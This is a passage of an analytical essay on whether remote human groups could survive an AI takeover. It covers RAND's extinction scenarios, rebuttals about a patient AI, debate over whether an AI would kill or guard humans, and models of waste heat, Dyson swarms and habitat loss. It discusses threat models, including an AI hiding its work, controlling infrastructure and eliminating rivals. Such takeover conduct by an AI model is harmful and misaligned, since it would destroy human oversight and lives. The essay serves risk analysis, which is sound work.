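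This reasoning works well for disasters that don't target anyone. If each of 1,000 islands independently had only a one per cent chance of escaping, at least one would almost certainly escape. But if an AI is checking the islands one after another, their chances are no longer independent, because a single decision about what to do with inhabited islands applies to all of them. Likewise, the Samoan quarantine stopped a disease that travelled with passengers, but it would not have stopped someone determined to deliver it.

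Boyd and Wilson were also looking for places that could help restart a technological civilisation, so their ranking favours countries with large, skilled populations. An AI guarding against rivals would deal with those refuges first. A poor island with no engineers might therefore be safer than Iceland in an AI takeover.

### What RAND found

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and he describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They excluded scenarios in which society collapses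 but some people survive, and they asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try.

The team looked at three technologies that people commonly regard as existential threats. It found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries hold a total of more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

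Disease worried the team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But he and his colleagues judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. Communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so the AI would have to take further action to reach them. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction and would not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length.

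Vermeer's figure of 800,000 survivors is less reassuring for small isolated groups than for large populations. If one person in 10,000 survives infection, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, but a band of 50 people who all caught the disease would have only about one chance in 200 of leaving any. A small group would therefore need to avoid the disease entirely, because one infected visitor could be enough to wipe it out.

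The third technology was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The team thought ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, since people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry could make enough of other, far more powerful greenhouse gases to leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, though they thought it unclear what part an AI would play. Living somewhere remote would not help, because the heat would reach every island.

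They also considered combinations. A disease could be somewhat less lethal and still kill everyone if the attacker also used nuclear weapons where people survived. A small surviving population could also die out in the next natural disaster because so few people would be left.

Vermeer sums up the result as very hard, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility". None of the scenarios could happen by accident, he says, and an AI that lacked any one of four things would fail:

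- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running, and keep acting, with no humans left to maintain it.

### What that means for an AI with no such aim

An indifferent AI by definition lacks the first item on this list. RAND researchers write that extinction by these three means is not plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Taken at face value, this suggests that an indifferent AI would be unlikely to kill everyone by these means during the takeover itself.

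An indifferent AI would kill people during a takeover to get control, and killing more of them would soon stop helping. Once it had disabled the armies and taken over the power stations and chip factories, an expedition to Tristan da Cunha would gain it almost nothing. Yet every version of RAND's disease scenario requires someone to make that expedition. A takeover by an indifferent AI would therefore probably leave some survivors, and if disease had done most of the killing, isolated groups that had kept it out would be heavily represented among them.

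Dependence on human workers would slow an AI down. Today's AI systems run on power grids and data centres that people maintain, so an AI that killed too many of those people would shut itself off. Until it had capable robots, it would have good reason to keep engineers alive, but less reason to spare isolated islanders, who don't maintain this infrastructure.

However, this reassurance applies only before a takeover. According to RAND's report, nobody could do geoengineering on the necessary scale unintentionally, partly because it would require hiding the work from human observers. After a takeover, humans could no longer stop the work, so an AI would have no need to hide it and could overheat the planet as a by-product of something else. The AI would also already control the physical systems, have no need to persuade anyone, and presumably run its own industry. The only requirement left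 would be the objective of causing extinction, but an expanding industry might kill people without that objective if it left nowhere habitable. RAND studied attacks on humanity, so its result tells us very little about the effects of industrial expansion.

### An AI in no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies threats to human survival, answered RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that nothing would limit a future AI to three methods, and that RAND's team was trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than itself. It mainly argued that RAND had got the order of events wrong, because conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and a country of nine million surrendered. An AI could likewise take control first and then, "if desired", cause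 extinction by any means and over any length of time.

In the comments, a reader complained that the reply never named a method RAND had missed. A defender of the post answered that whoever controls a population can do what they want with it, such as ordering one part to kill another. The defender added that an AI that had taken control wouldn't need to hurry, since it would probably keep control and have billions of years to carry out its plans.

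This is a strong criticism of RAND. The main obstacle to RAND's plague was that isolated communities are hard to reach, which is mostly a problem for an attacker who is short of time. If a hidden community has a one per cent chance of being discovered each year, its chance of staying hidden for a thousand years is about one in 23,000. Hiding would be nearly hopeless against a patient AI that wanted everyone dead.

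This argument depends on the words "if desired". Extra time makes it easier for an AI to do what it wants, but an indifferent AI doesn't want anyone dead, so it could leave an island alone for a billion years. The islanders would still be at risk even if the AI never hunted them, because a long period of control gives industry more time to spread and the AI more chances to find a use for the island.

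The Rotterdam example even suggests that isolated people could escape a takeover. The raid came after several days of fighting, so the conquest killed more than 1,150 people, but they were still a tiny share of the country's population. If an AI could gain control with so few deaths, it could do so without harming anyone on a remote island. Some islanders might not notice. India has held sovereignty over North Sentinel since 1947 but has never governed the people who live there. An AI that ruled the world could also leave them ungoverned.

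### Would an AI look for harmless people?

An AI with no wish to kill people might still kill them to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. It could watch them instead, but its surveillance would have to catch every attempt, even by clever people doing their best to defeat it. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks removing them would be much easier than watching them.

Carl Shulman, who disputed several of Soares's claims in the discussion under the post, argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human. The resources needed would not be large compared with the energy that human bodies need, let alone compared with a trillionth of all resources. These guards would be more copies of machines that the AI already used everywhere else. Christiano similarly estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious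 trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

Whether this is right depends on when the AI has to supply the energy for guarding people. A human body uses about 100 watts. Suppose that guarding one person takes ten times as much, or a kilowatt. Guarding everyone now alive would then take about 8 trillion watts, roughly one part in 46 trillion of the Sun's output. Shulman is plainly right about an AI that has built a Dyson swarm, a shell of collectors that captures most of the Sun's light. But the same amount is more than 40 per cent of all the energy that humanity uses today. It would be a substantial drain on an AI that had only just taken over Earth's power stations, and the AI would also have most to fear from a rival at that stage.

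Christiano accepts that weaker AIs are more dangerous in this respect. He thinks a weak AI might find that killing most humans was the easiest way to win a conflict, or the only way to be sure they were harmless. It might also make threats and carry them out. But such an AI has little force to spare, and would presumably use it where people threatened it. People in remote places would then have most to fear from effects that spread beyond the fighting, above all disease and failed harvests.

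Soares's argument applies to some isolated people much more than others. Missile submarines are the most isolated vessels on Earth and among the most heavily armed, so an AI would have reason to find them before almost anything else. Computer engineers in a well-stocked bunker might try to build a rival AI. The inhabitants of Tristan da Cunha have radios and some modern machinery but cannot make computer chips, and the most they could do is shelter people who know how.

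The Sentinelese, who have no electricity, could not build a superintelligence, and they would not try to outwit surveillance they didn't know about. At most, their descendants might industrialise one day. Our own ancestors took more than 10,000 years to get from the first farms to the first computers, so an AI could check on the island once a decade and be in no danger of a surprise. Even full-time guards would use very little power. At a kilowatt per islander, guarding 50 people would take 50 kilowatts, about the output of a small car engine.

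A superintelligence could guard isolated people with little effort, but it could also kill them with little effort, and it would only have to do that once. The ease of guarding them therefore doesn't mean they would be safe. The forest wouldn't hide them for long either. Daily Thanthi reports that India is considering drones, satellites and thermal cameras to count the Sentinelese for its 2027 census without landing, and a superintelligence could presumably do better.

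Shulman's remark about machines that the AI already has everywhere else may matter more here than his estimate of the resources required. An AI that ruled Earth would probably monitor the whole surface anyway, for fires, equipment faults and signs of rival AIs. Monitoring one more island would then take almost no extra resources, while killing the islanders would mean sending something there. An AI that sought only to save resources would therefore leave them alone. If it had no such system, or if its machines were already working on the island, killing them could take fewer resources than leaving them alone. Since both options would take so little, the decision would probably depend on something else, such as a use for the land or even a very slight preference about the people living on it.

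## Would continued industrial growth leave anywhere on Earth habitable?

An AI with no reason to attack an island could still make it unlivable through what it builds elsewhere. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* lists several ways this might happen. The AI could cover Earth's surface with machinery, scorch it with waste heat, capture all the Sun's light, cool the planet close to absolute zero for efficient computing, or take it apart for raw materials. The article gives no figures for how much growth each of these would take, but we can estimate this roughly by counting how many times humanity's rate of energy use, now about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), would have to double.

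### Covering the land and sea

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, works out a possible design for a power supply that multiplies as fast as possible. His solar panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would roll it out over the ground, fix it with steel staples and replace it after a year. The film relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Covering all of Earth's land with it would yield about 6,000 TW, or 300 times what humanity uses now. Reaching that level would take just over eight doublings.

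Materials might run short before then. By Binder's own figures, the job needs 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, and known resources come to 1.5 billion, less than a third of that. Yet he says copper would become a problem only once most of the land was covered. The AI would have to use other metals or mine much poorer rock, but a superintelligence could probably do either.

Crops and forests would die under the film, and so would anyone who lived off them. Remoteness would help for a while, because carrying power a long way takes a lot of metal. Binder estimates that his system, with batteries, would take about 5 days to generate the energy that went into it if the power travelled 100 kilometres, and 28 days if it travelled 3,000. Tristan da Cunha is steep, cloudy and remote, and makes up less than a millionth of Earth's land, so an AI that took the best sites first would reach it very late.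 But distance is weaker protection than these figures suggest, because a data centre could use the power on the spot and send out only information.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times today's energy use, or 60,000 TW. All the sunlight that falls on land is only about half of that, so the AI would have to cover much of the sea too. Floating panels would starve the plankton that fish depend on, so islanders would lose their catch even if nobody touched their island. Nobody has built anything like this in the open ocean, where storms would keep tearing it up.

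Covering the surface requires less new technology than any other mechanism but is also the least thorough. Cliffs, small islands and places with months of winter darkness might never be worth covering, and some people could survive there.

### Changing the air and water

Pollution reaches places where nothing is built. Binder lists at least 7.5 trillion tonnes of carbon in coal, oil and gas. Burning all of it would use up less than 2 per cent of the oxygen in the air, too little to suffocate anyone. But if the carbon dioxide stayed in the air, its concentration would rise to about nine times today's level. At the usual estimate of 3 °C per doubling, that would warm the Earth by roughly another 10 °C.

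An AI that did not care about people would have less reason than humans to limit global warming. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026), Binder calculates that an automated economy would double about once a year with fossil fuels and closer to once every two years without them. He assumes people might accept slower growth for the sake of the climate. An indifferent AI would do so only if the warming harmed its own operations.

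Warming of 10 °C would ruin farming across much of the tropics, but people could still live in the far north and south. The stronger greenhouse gases that worried RAND's team could make those regions uninhabitable too, but an AI would have to produce them in enormous quantities, either for some industrial purpose or through leaks it didn't bother to stop. It might also let toxic metals and solvents run into the sea, since its machines would not need food from it. Such pollution could kill remote communities, but whether it would kill all of them depends on industrial processes that nobody can predict.

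### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so extra heat raises the temperature until the outflow catches up. Radiation grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature, which means that temperature grows with the fourth root of the heat supplied:

T = T₀ × (1 + Q/P)^¼

T₀ is today's average surface temperature, 288 kelvin or 15 °C. P is the sunlight Earth absorbs, and Q is the heat industry adds. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) derives this formula to study how long any planet with a growing industrial civilisation could stay habitable.

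The inputs are well known. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre and Earth reflects about 30 per cent of it, which leaves about 120,000 TW absorbed. Balbi and Lingam put humanity's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, or an average of 20.5 TW. The physicist Thomas Murphy uses 18 TW (Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, 2022). Starting from 20 TW, the formula gives these results:

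| Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Average warming | Doublings needed | Time at 3% growth a year | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 °C | 5.9 | 139 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 7 °C | 9.2 | 216 years | 9 years |
| 18% | 12 °C | 10.1 | 236 years | 10 years |
| 72% | 42 °C | 12.1 | 283 years | 12 years |
| 100% | 54 °C | 12.6 | 294 years | 13 years |

Balbi and Lingam identify three dangerous levels of warming. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might make ecosystems collapse worldwide. With 12 °C of warming, heat stress would make large areas unlivable for humans and most other mammals, though people could still move towards the poles. With about 42 °C of warming, the upper atmosphere would become moist enough for the planet to start losing its oceans to space. The average surface temperature would then be 57 °C, and it is hard to see how anyone could live outdoors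 anywhere.

Murphy gets similar results, though he adds a fixed 33 °C for the natural greenhouse effect, while Balbi and Lingam scale it up with the rest of the surface temperature. When added heat equals absorbed sunlight, his method gives about 48 °C of warming rather than their 54 °C. With energy use growing at 2.3 per cent a year, he finds that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He offers this as proof that such growth can't continue, not as a forecast, and notes that growth in energy use has already slowed over the past 50 years.

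Both methods probably understate the warming. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations of the heat that the United States and western Europe might release in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The gap could be much wider for large amounts of heat, because warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists usually estimate that this would cause 3 °C of warming with these effects included. If the same ratio held, added heat equal to 10 per cent of absorbed sunlight, or 24 watts per square metre, would warm the planet by about 18 °C instead of 7 °C.

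The ocean would delay this warming a little. Heating its top 100 metres by 7 °C would take about three years, even if all the added heat went into the water. That is a short delay if industry grows at 3 per cent a year, but if industry doubled every year, it would grow eightfold in that time.

#### Which kinds of power add heat

The table counts every watt as extra heat. That is correct for nuclear power and for power beamed from space, because the energy would not otherwise have reached Earth's surface. It is mostly wrong for solar panels on the ground, since sunlight that Earth absorbs turns into heat whether or not it powers a machine first.

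Solar panels warm the planet if they are darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel would add heat equal to at most 30 per cent of its output. Real panels waste most of the light, so they add more heat for each useful watt. The total warming is limited because a planet can't absorb more light than reaches it. A completely black Earth would be only about 27 °C warmer by the formula. If Binder's film covered all the land and cut the share of light that the ground reflects from 20 per cent to 5, the warming would be less than 3 °C.

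This weakens the waste-heat argument considerably. Ground-based solar, which Binder thinks could grow faster than any other kind of power, would run out of land before it heated the planet to lethal levels. To heat it that much, the AI would need another source. If the AI could extract all the uranium in the sea, about 4.5 billion tonnes, splitting it would supply 12,000 TW for roughly 900 years. But Binder thinks nuclear plants would be slow to build, and fusion remains speculative. Power from space could grow much further, but an AI with that much industry in space might prefer to use the power there.

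The physics of waste heat is therefore about as certain as any physics, but it is much less certain that an AI would choose to release so much heat on Earth.

### How fast could industry double?

Robot production today gives a slow baseline for industrial growth. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study published by the research institute Epoch AI, found that output across five kinds of robot had been doubling about every three years on average. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and current supplies of precision gears would allow about 500,000 a year. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best and more than two years in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and workers run production, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots.

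Binder estimates how fast the US economy could grow once robots build robots. He uses the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Steel mills need machines, machine makers need steel, and both need electricity. He assumes that robots and computers replace all the workers and that the economy spends all its output on expanding itself. Using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann, he calculates that it could then double about once a year at most.

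Binder assumes no new technology apart from AI that can do human work. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, he supposes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000, which it would earn back in six weeks. He finds that the results change little if robots and computing cost ten times as much, if ores get poorer, or if new factories take months to open. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* includes a separate construction delay for each industry and gives growth of 0.68 a year, so the economy still doubles in about a year. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

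Growth would be slower at first because today's factories mostly make consumer goods. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. If it then doubled every year, and all of it came from sources that add heat, the added heat would reach 10 per cent of absorbed sunlight after about 13 years and 100 per cent after about 17. If every doubling after the first took two years, it would reach those levels after about 20 and 27 years. These projections extend Binder's method well beyond its range, since he expects new technology to make his assumptions outdated after a few doublings.

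Energy supply alone could grow much faster. Binder's plastic panels could double in ten days to a month, accounting for the factories that make them and for transport delays. He presents this as a limit on energy production only, and accepts that robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains, might hold back the rest of the economy.

One commenter on Binder's series thought advanced chips could become the bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling, because chip-making is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, so it could build far more capacity than it used. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. That is a fair question if humans are in charge, but an AI whose goal is more factories doesn't need customers. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects more broadly that Binder has shown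 such growth to be possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

Even at 1 per cent growth a year, added heat would reach 10 per cent of absorbed sunlight in about 640 years. Slower growth would give an isolated community, such as the one on Tristan da Cunha, many more generations, but their descendants would survive only if growth eventually stopped.

### Cutting off the sunlight

Forethought estimates that solar collectors in space could supply about a billion times as much energy as Earth's surface offers, so an AI that always gains from more energy would have a strong reason to build them. A full Dyson swarm would capture about 380 trillion trillion watts. Reaching that from today's energy use would take 44 doublings, or 44 years at one doubling a year, although nobody knows whether factories in space could multiply nearly that fast.

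If the swarm's collectors formed a shell as far from the Sun as Earth is, and weighed as little per square metre as Binder's film, their total mass would be about a twelfth of Mercury's. To build them, the AI would need factories in space that could mine and smelt ore and copy themselves without supplies from Earth. No one has built such a factory, but doing so would not require new physics.

The loss of sunlight would kill people long before the swarm was complete. By the same formula as before, a 10 per cent cut in sunlight cools Earth by about 7 °C, somewhat more than the temperature difference between today and the last ice age. Once the AI's collectors cover 1 per cent of the sky around the Sun, fewer than seven further doublings complete the swarm.

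How cold a dark Earth would get depends on where the collectors radiate their waste heat, which they give off as infrared. If they orbited between Earth and the Sun, some of that heat would fall on Earth and might keep it from freezing. If they sent it in another direction, Earth would have only its internal heat left and would eventually cool to about −240 °C. In both cases crops, forests and plankton would die, because they can't live on infrared.

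The swarm probably wouldn't leave a gap for Earth by chance. Anything that orbits the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on every circuit, and as the swarm filled up, more and more collectors would pass between Earth and the Sun. To keep sunlight reaching Earth, the AI would have to time or steer the collectors for that purpose, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to do so.

Darkness would kill the people in nearly every refuge that could otherwise withstand the loss of land or a hotter climate. The Sentinelese and the people of Tristan da Cunha would starve. The exceptions would be people with a reactor or volcanic heat who could grow food under lamps, which takes very roughly 10 kilowatts per person. Iceland already generates enough geothermal electricity to feed tens of thousands of people this way. Survivors would also have to keep making new lamps, pumps and turbines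 indefinitely without trade, and those relying on volcanic heat would need the AI to have no use for it.

### Taking the planet apart

About 12 million tonnes of rock and metal lie beneath each square metre of Earth's surface, and almost none of it is useful to an AI where it is. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt mentions dismantling Earth as one way industrial expansion might kill people.

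Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules. An industry running on 120,000 TW would need more than 60 million years to supply that much energy, but a complete Dyson swarm could supply it in about a week. Dismantling would therefore come after the swarm, if it happened at all. A dismantled Earth would leave no refuge, even in bunkers with their own reactors.

Dismantling Earth is the most speculative mechanism on the list. Asteroids, moons and small planets such as Mercury are far easier to take apart, and an AI might have enough matter without Earth. But the case for extinction doesn't depend much on this mechanism, because by the time an AI could dismantle Earth, it could already have cut off the sunlight, leaving only a few people alive in sealed shelters.

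### Could an AI leave people room by accident?

The argument so far depends on growth continuing and its effects reaching Earth. An indifferent AI might stop that growth or keep its effects away from Earth for its own reasons, and people might survive as a by-product.

#### Moving industry into space

Space offers constant sunlight and plenty of room to get rid of heat. Balbi and Lingam suggest that a growing civilisation could avoid overheating its home planet by moving its industry elsewhere. An AI that did this early enough might never cover the land or heat the air, and people on a remote island might be barely affected.

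Relying on industry to move into space has two problems. First, all the mines and factories are on Earth now, and nobody knows how many times industry would have to double here before industry in space could support itself. Second, industry in space leads towards a Dyson swarm. Even if its energy use grew at only 1 per cent a year, it would reach the Sun's full output in about 3,000 years, and Earth would go dark in the last few centuries of that period. Moving industry off Earth could therefore give people a very long reprieve, but it would save them permanently only if the AI then stopped growing, or left most of the Sun's light alone for some reason of its own.

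#### Preferring a cool planet

An AI would have its own reasons to control Earth's temperature, since heat is bad for machines too. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if AI computing keeps growing exponentially, thermodynamics will become its main limit. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run*, a peer-reviewed economics paper, models waste heat as damaging production and finds that growth can last only if something is done about the heat.

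The best temperature for an AI's machines is very unlikely to fall within the few tens of degrees that people can live in. Many of today's chips work at 70 °C, which is about what Earth's average surface temperature would be if industry released as much heat as the planet absorbs from sunlight. Colder computers can in principle do more with each joule, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls in proportion to temperature, but they also get rid of heat much more slowly. For a planet-sized computer working at that theoretical limit, doubling the absolute temperature would allow eight times as many operations a second and use sixteen times as much power. An AI that was short of energy would therefore want Earth to be extremely cold, while one that was short of surface area would want it as hot as its machines could stand.

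The method of cooling could also be fatal. Balbi and Lingam mention shades in space that block some of the Sun's light. If industry added heat equal to half the sunlight Earth absorbs, a shade would have to block half the sunlight to offset it. Harvests could then fail everywhere for lack of light, even if the average temperature stayed at a comfortable 15 °C.

#### Stopping

The remaining possibility is that growth ends. Balbi and Lingam treat this as one of the main ways a civilisation could survive on its planet, and Murphy thinks humanity's energy use will level off or fall, perhaps within decades. Their reasons include exhausted fossil fuels and an end to population growth, but neither would limit a superintelligence with access to the Sun's energy.

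An AI might still stop expanding because its goals were satisfied or because it disliked change. In Forethought's July 2026 interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable, since whoever holds back falls behind. This argument applies to rival AIs but not to a single AI that already holds all the power. Greenblatt adds that even an AI that didn't want to expand rapidly might kill people as a side effect of its other activities.

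The outcome would depend heavily on when growth stopped. At 100 times today's energy use, solar panels would cover about a third of the land, or nuclear plants would warm the planet by a little over 1 °C. Many remote communities could survive either. At 1,000 times, Binder's panels would no longer fit on all the land, and nuclear plants producing the same power would warm the planet by 11 °C before feedbacks. That tenfold increase takes between three and four doublings, which an AI growing at Binder's yearly rate would complete in less than four years. People would be safe only if the AI happened to stop before then.

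## What do the species that humans have driven extinct show?

People who expect an indifferent AI to kill everyone often point to what humans have done to other animals. Humans became far more capable than any other species and took over land and water for their own purposes. Many species died out as a result, mostly because their habitats had changed, though hardly anyone wanted them gone. By analogy, an AI far more capable than humans could end our species without wanting to if it had other uses for the places where we live.

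Humans have driven some species extinct while presumably having nothing against them. Parreys' thermal snail is a clear example. It lived only in Lake Pețea, a Romanian lake fed by warm springs. People pumped out so much groundwater that the lake almost dried up in 2014, and the snail disappeared from the wild that year. Attempts to breed it in captivity failed, and the last one died in June 2016, as Fräßdorf (2026) recounts in *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*. Her list also includes a snail from near Barcelona, whose habitat probably disappeared under a port, factories and building work for the 1992 Olympics. The long-spine bream, a fish, died out after people drained its lake and marshes in Turkey and Syria.

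Cases like these show that a powerful species can wipe out a harmless one as a side effect, but not how often this happens or whether humans are much like the species it happens to.

### How many species, and what killed them

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), the standard register of extinction risk, records extinctions since 1500. Its July 2026 edition listed 951 species as extinct. That total includes 83 species that are extinct only in the wild, according to ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026). The count was 873 in 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019), but part of the rise comes from older extinctions that were recorded late. For example, the brush-tailed bettong, a small Australian marsupial, probably died out in the 1920s but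 was not listed as extinct until 2026.

Many more species are in danger. By December 2026 assessors had examined 180,090 species and classed 50,633 of them, or 28 per cent, as threatened, according to Down To Earth's *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction*. Biologists have assessed some groups far more thoroughly than others, so these species are not a fair sample of all life. Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* (2026) covers only groups in which more than 80 per cent of species have been assessed. IUCN had assessed all bird species by October 2025 and put the threatened share at 11.5 per cent. Among freshwater molluscs the share is 44 per cent, and about 4 per cent are already extinct.

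The best-known larger figure comes from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, which estimated in 2019 that about a million of the perhaps eight million animal and plant species face extinction. That number is an extrapolation to species that nobody has assessed, most of which are unnamed.

In 2016 Sean Maxwell and colleagues looked at what endangers about 8,700 species that the Red List classed as threatened or nearly so. Most species face several dangers at once, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent:

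- Overexploitation, meaning logging, hunting, fishing and gathering, affected 72 per cent.
- Farming affected 62 per cent.
- Invasive species and disease affected 26 per cent.
- Climate change affected 19 per cent.

Logging, which destroys the habitat of forest animals, was the largest part of overexploitation. Hunting affected only about a fifth of the species.

The causes of past extinctions look rather different. IPBES reported in 2023 that invasive species had contributed to 60 per cent of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16 per cent. Australia has lost more than 40 mammal species since Europeans settled there, and Fräßdorf names the cats and foxes they brought as among the main causes. Settlers didn't want the cats to exterminate bettongs, so these extinctions still count as unintended. But foxes kill animals one by one, and it is not obvious what part of an AI's industry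 would do the same to people. Draining lakes and felling forests more closely resemble the industrial expansion that would supposedly kill us.

Climate change has caused few extinctions so far, but one of them closely resembles the case of people on a remote island. The Bramble Cay melomys was a rodent that lived only on a coral island of a few hectares between Australia and New Guinea. As the sea rose, storms repeatedly flooded the island and killed most of its plants. The melomys was last seen in 2009. People had visited the island for turtles and seabird eggs and built a lighthouse there, but the flooding wiped out the melomys, and most of the emissions that helped raise the sea came from thousands of kilometres away.

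### How much habitat can a species lose?

Ecologists have two simple models of how lost habitat turns into lost species. One starts from the observation that a larger area holds more species, though not in proportion:

S = c × A^z

S is the number of species, A is the area, and c is a constant for the region and the kind of organism. The exponent z is often around 0.25. If people destroy part of a habitat, the share of species that survives in the long run is the share of habitat left, raised to the power z. With a tenth of the habitat left, the surviving share is 0.1^0.25, or 0.56, so 44 per cent of the species eventually die out.

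| Habitat destroyed | Species eventually lost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 99% | 68% |
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

The formula predicted extinctions accurately in eastern North America, where settlers cleared about half of the forest. Stuart Pimm and Robert Askins pointed out in 1995 that the region had about 160 species of forest bird, but only 28 of them lived nowhere else. The rest could survive elsewhere. The formula predicts the loss of 16 per cent of the 28, which is between four and five species, and about four had died out, including the passenger pigeon and the Carolina parakeet.

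The formula is not always so accurate. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in 2011 that ecologists who run it backwards overestimate extinctions, because the area that must be destroyed to eliminate a species is generally larger than the area that must be searched to find its first member. Still, most species generally survive even severe habitat loss, and the last few per cent of habitat matter enormously. Humans resemble the widespread birds, since we live on every continent and could survive losing any one of them, but that range would not protect us if the destruction covered the whole planet.

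The second model follows a single species. Richard Levins proposed it in 1969, and later ecologists added habitat destruction. The species lives in many separate patches. It dies out in each occupied patch at a rate *e*, and colonists from occupied patches settle empty ones at a rate *c*. If *p* is the share of all patches that are occupied and *h* is the share that is still habitable, then

dp/dt = c × p × (h − p) − e × p

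The population settles at p = h − e/c. If *h* falls to e/c or below, that level is zero and the species dies out, even though there are still places where it could live.

Suppose a local population has a 2 per cent chance of dying out each year (*e* = 0.02) and the colonisation rate *c* is 0.1 a year, so that *e/c* is 0.2. In an untouched landscape, the species occupies 80 per cent of the patches. If half of the patches are destroyed, it ends up in 30 per cent of the original number. Once only a fifth are left, the species will eventually die out, because colonists find empty patches too rarely to replace the populations that fail.

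Communities of human survivors would be in a somewhat similar position if an AI's industry cut them off from each other. If each failed once in 500 years on average and could found a new one only once in 1,000 years, e/c would be 2. They would then die out because the AI's industry made travel so hard, even if it destroyed no habitable land. People choose where to settle, though, and can prepare for bad years, so this probably exaggerates the danger to large communities.

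#### Extinction debt

The species in these models can survive for hundreds of years after destruction has doomed them. Ecologists call these doomed but still living species an extinction debt. In the Levins example, destroying 85 per cent of the patches at random leaves the species in 12 per cent of the original patches. That share falls to 3.7 per cent after one century, 1.8 per cent after two, and 0.3 per cent after five.

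Real delays can be long too. Thomas Brooks and colleagues studied birds in patches of Kenyan rainforest in the 1990s and estimated that a patch of about 1,000 hectares takes around 50 years to lose half of the species it will eventually lose. Such delays partly explain why 28 per cent of assessed species are threatened but only about half a per cent have died out, though many threatened species are not doomed.

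For the same reason, a count of people ten years after a takeover would be a poor guide to whether humanity had survived it. Humans have an advantage over birds, because we can notice a debt and sometimes do something about it. Irrigation, for example, can make up for lost rain if there is still a river, but it would not help much if an AI's machines were using the river.

### Two isolated last populations

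About 10,000 years ago, rising seas separated Wrangel Island from the coast of Siberia. Woolly mammoths disappeared from the mainland around then, but a population on the island survived until about 4,000 years ago. In 2024 Marianne Dehasque, Love Dalén and colleagues reported, based on the island mammoths' DNA, that the population had begun with at most eight animals, grew to 200 or 300 within 20 generations, and stayed about that size for some 6,000 years.

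The mammoths were badly inbred, but their DNA shows no gradual decline towards extinction. Dehasque and colleagues concluded that something sudden must have killed them, perhaps a disease or a run of extreme weather. Archaeologists have found no evidence that people hunted them, and the oldest human traces on the island date from a few centuries after the last known mammoth.

Isolation therefore protected the mammoths from whatever killed the rest of their kind, whether that was hunters, a warming climate or both. But it also left a population so small that one chance event, which mammoths spread across Siberia would have survived, was enough to wipe it out. If the last mammoths never met humans, their extinction isn't an example of human indifference.

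Steller's sea cow is a better example. This relative of the manatee grew up to eight or nine metres long and fed on kelp in shallow water. By the eighteenth century it survived only around the Commander Islands, between Kamchatka and Alaska, where nobody lived. In 1741 a Russian expedition led by Vitus Bering ran aground there, and the ship's naturalist, Georg Steller, described the animal. The survivors went home with valuable sea otter furs, and hunters then came to the islands for more.

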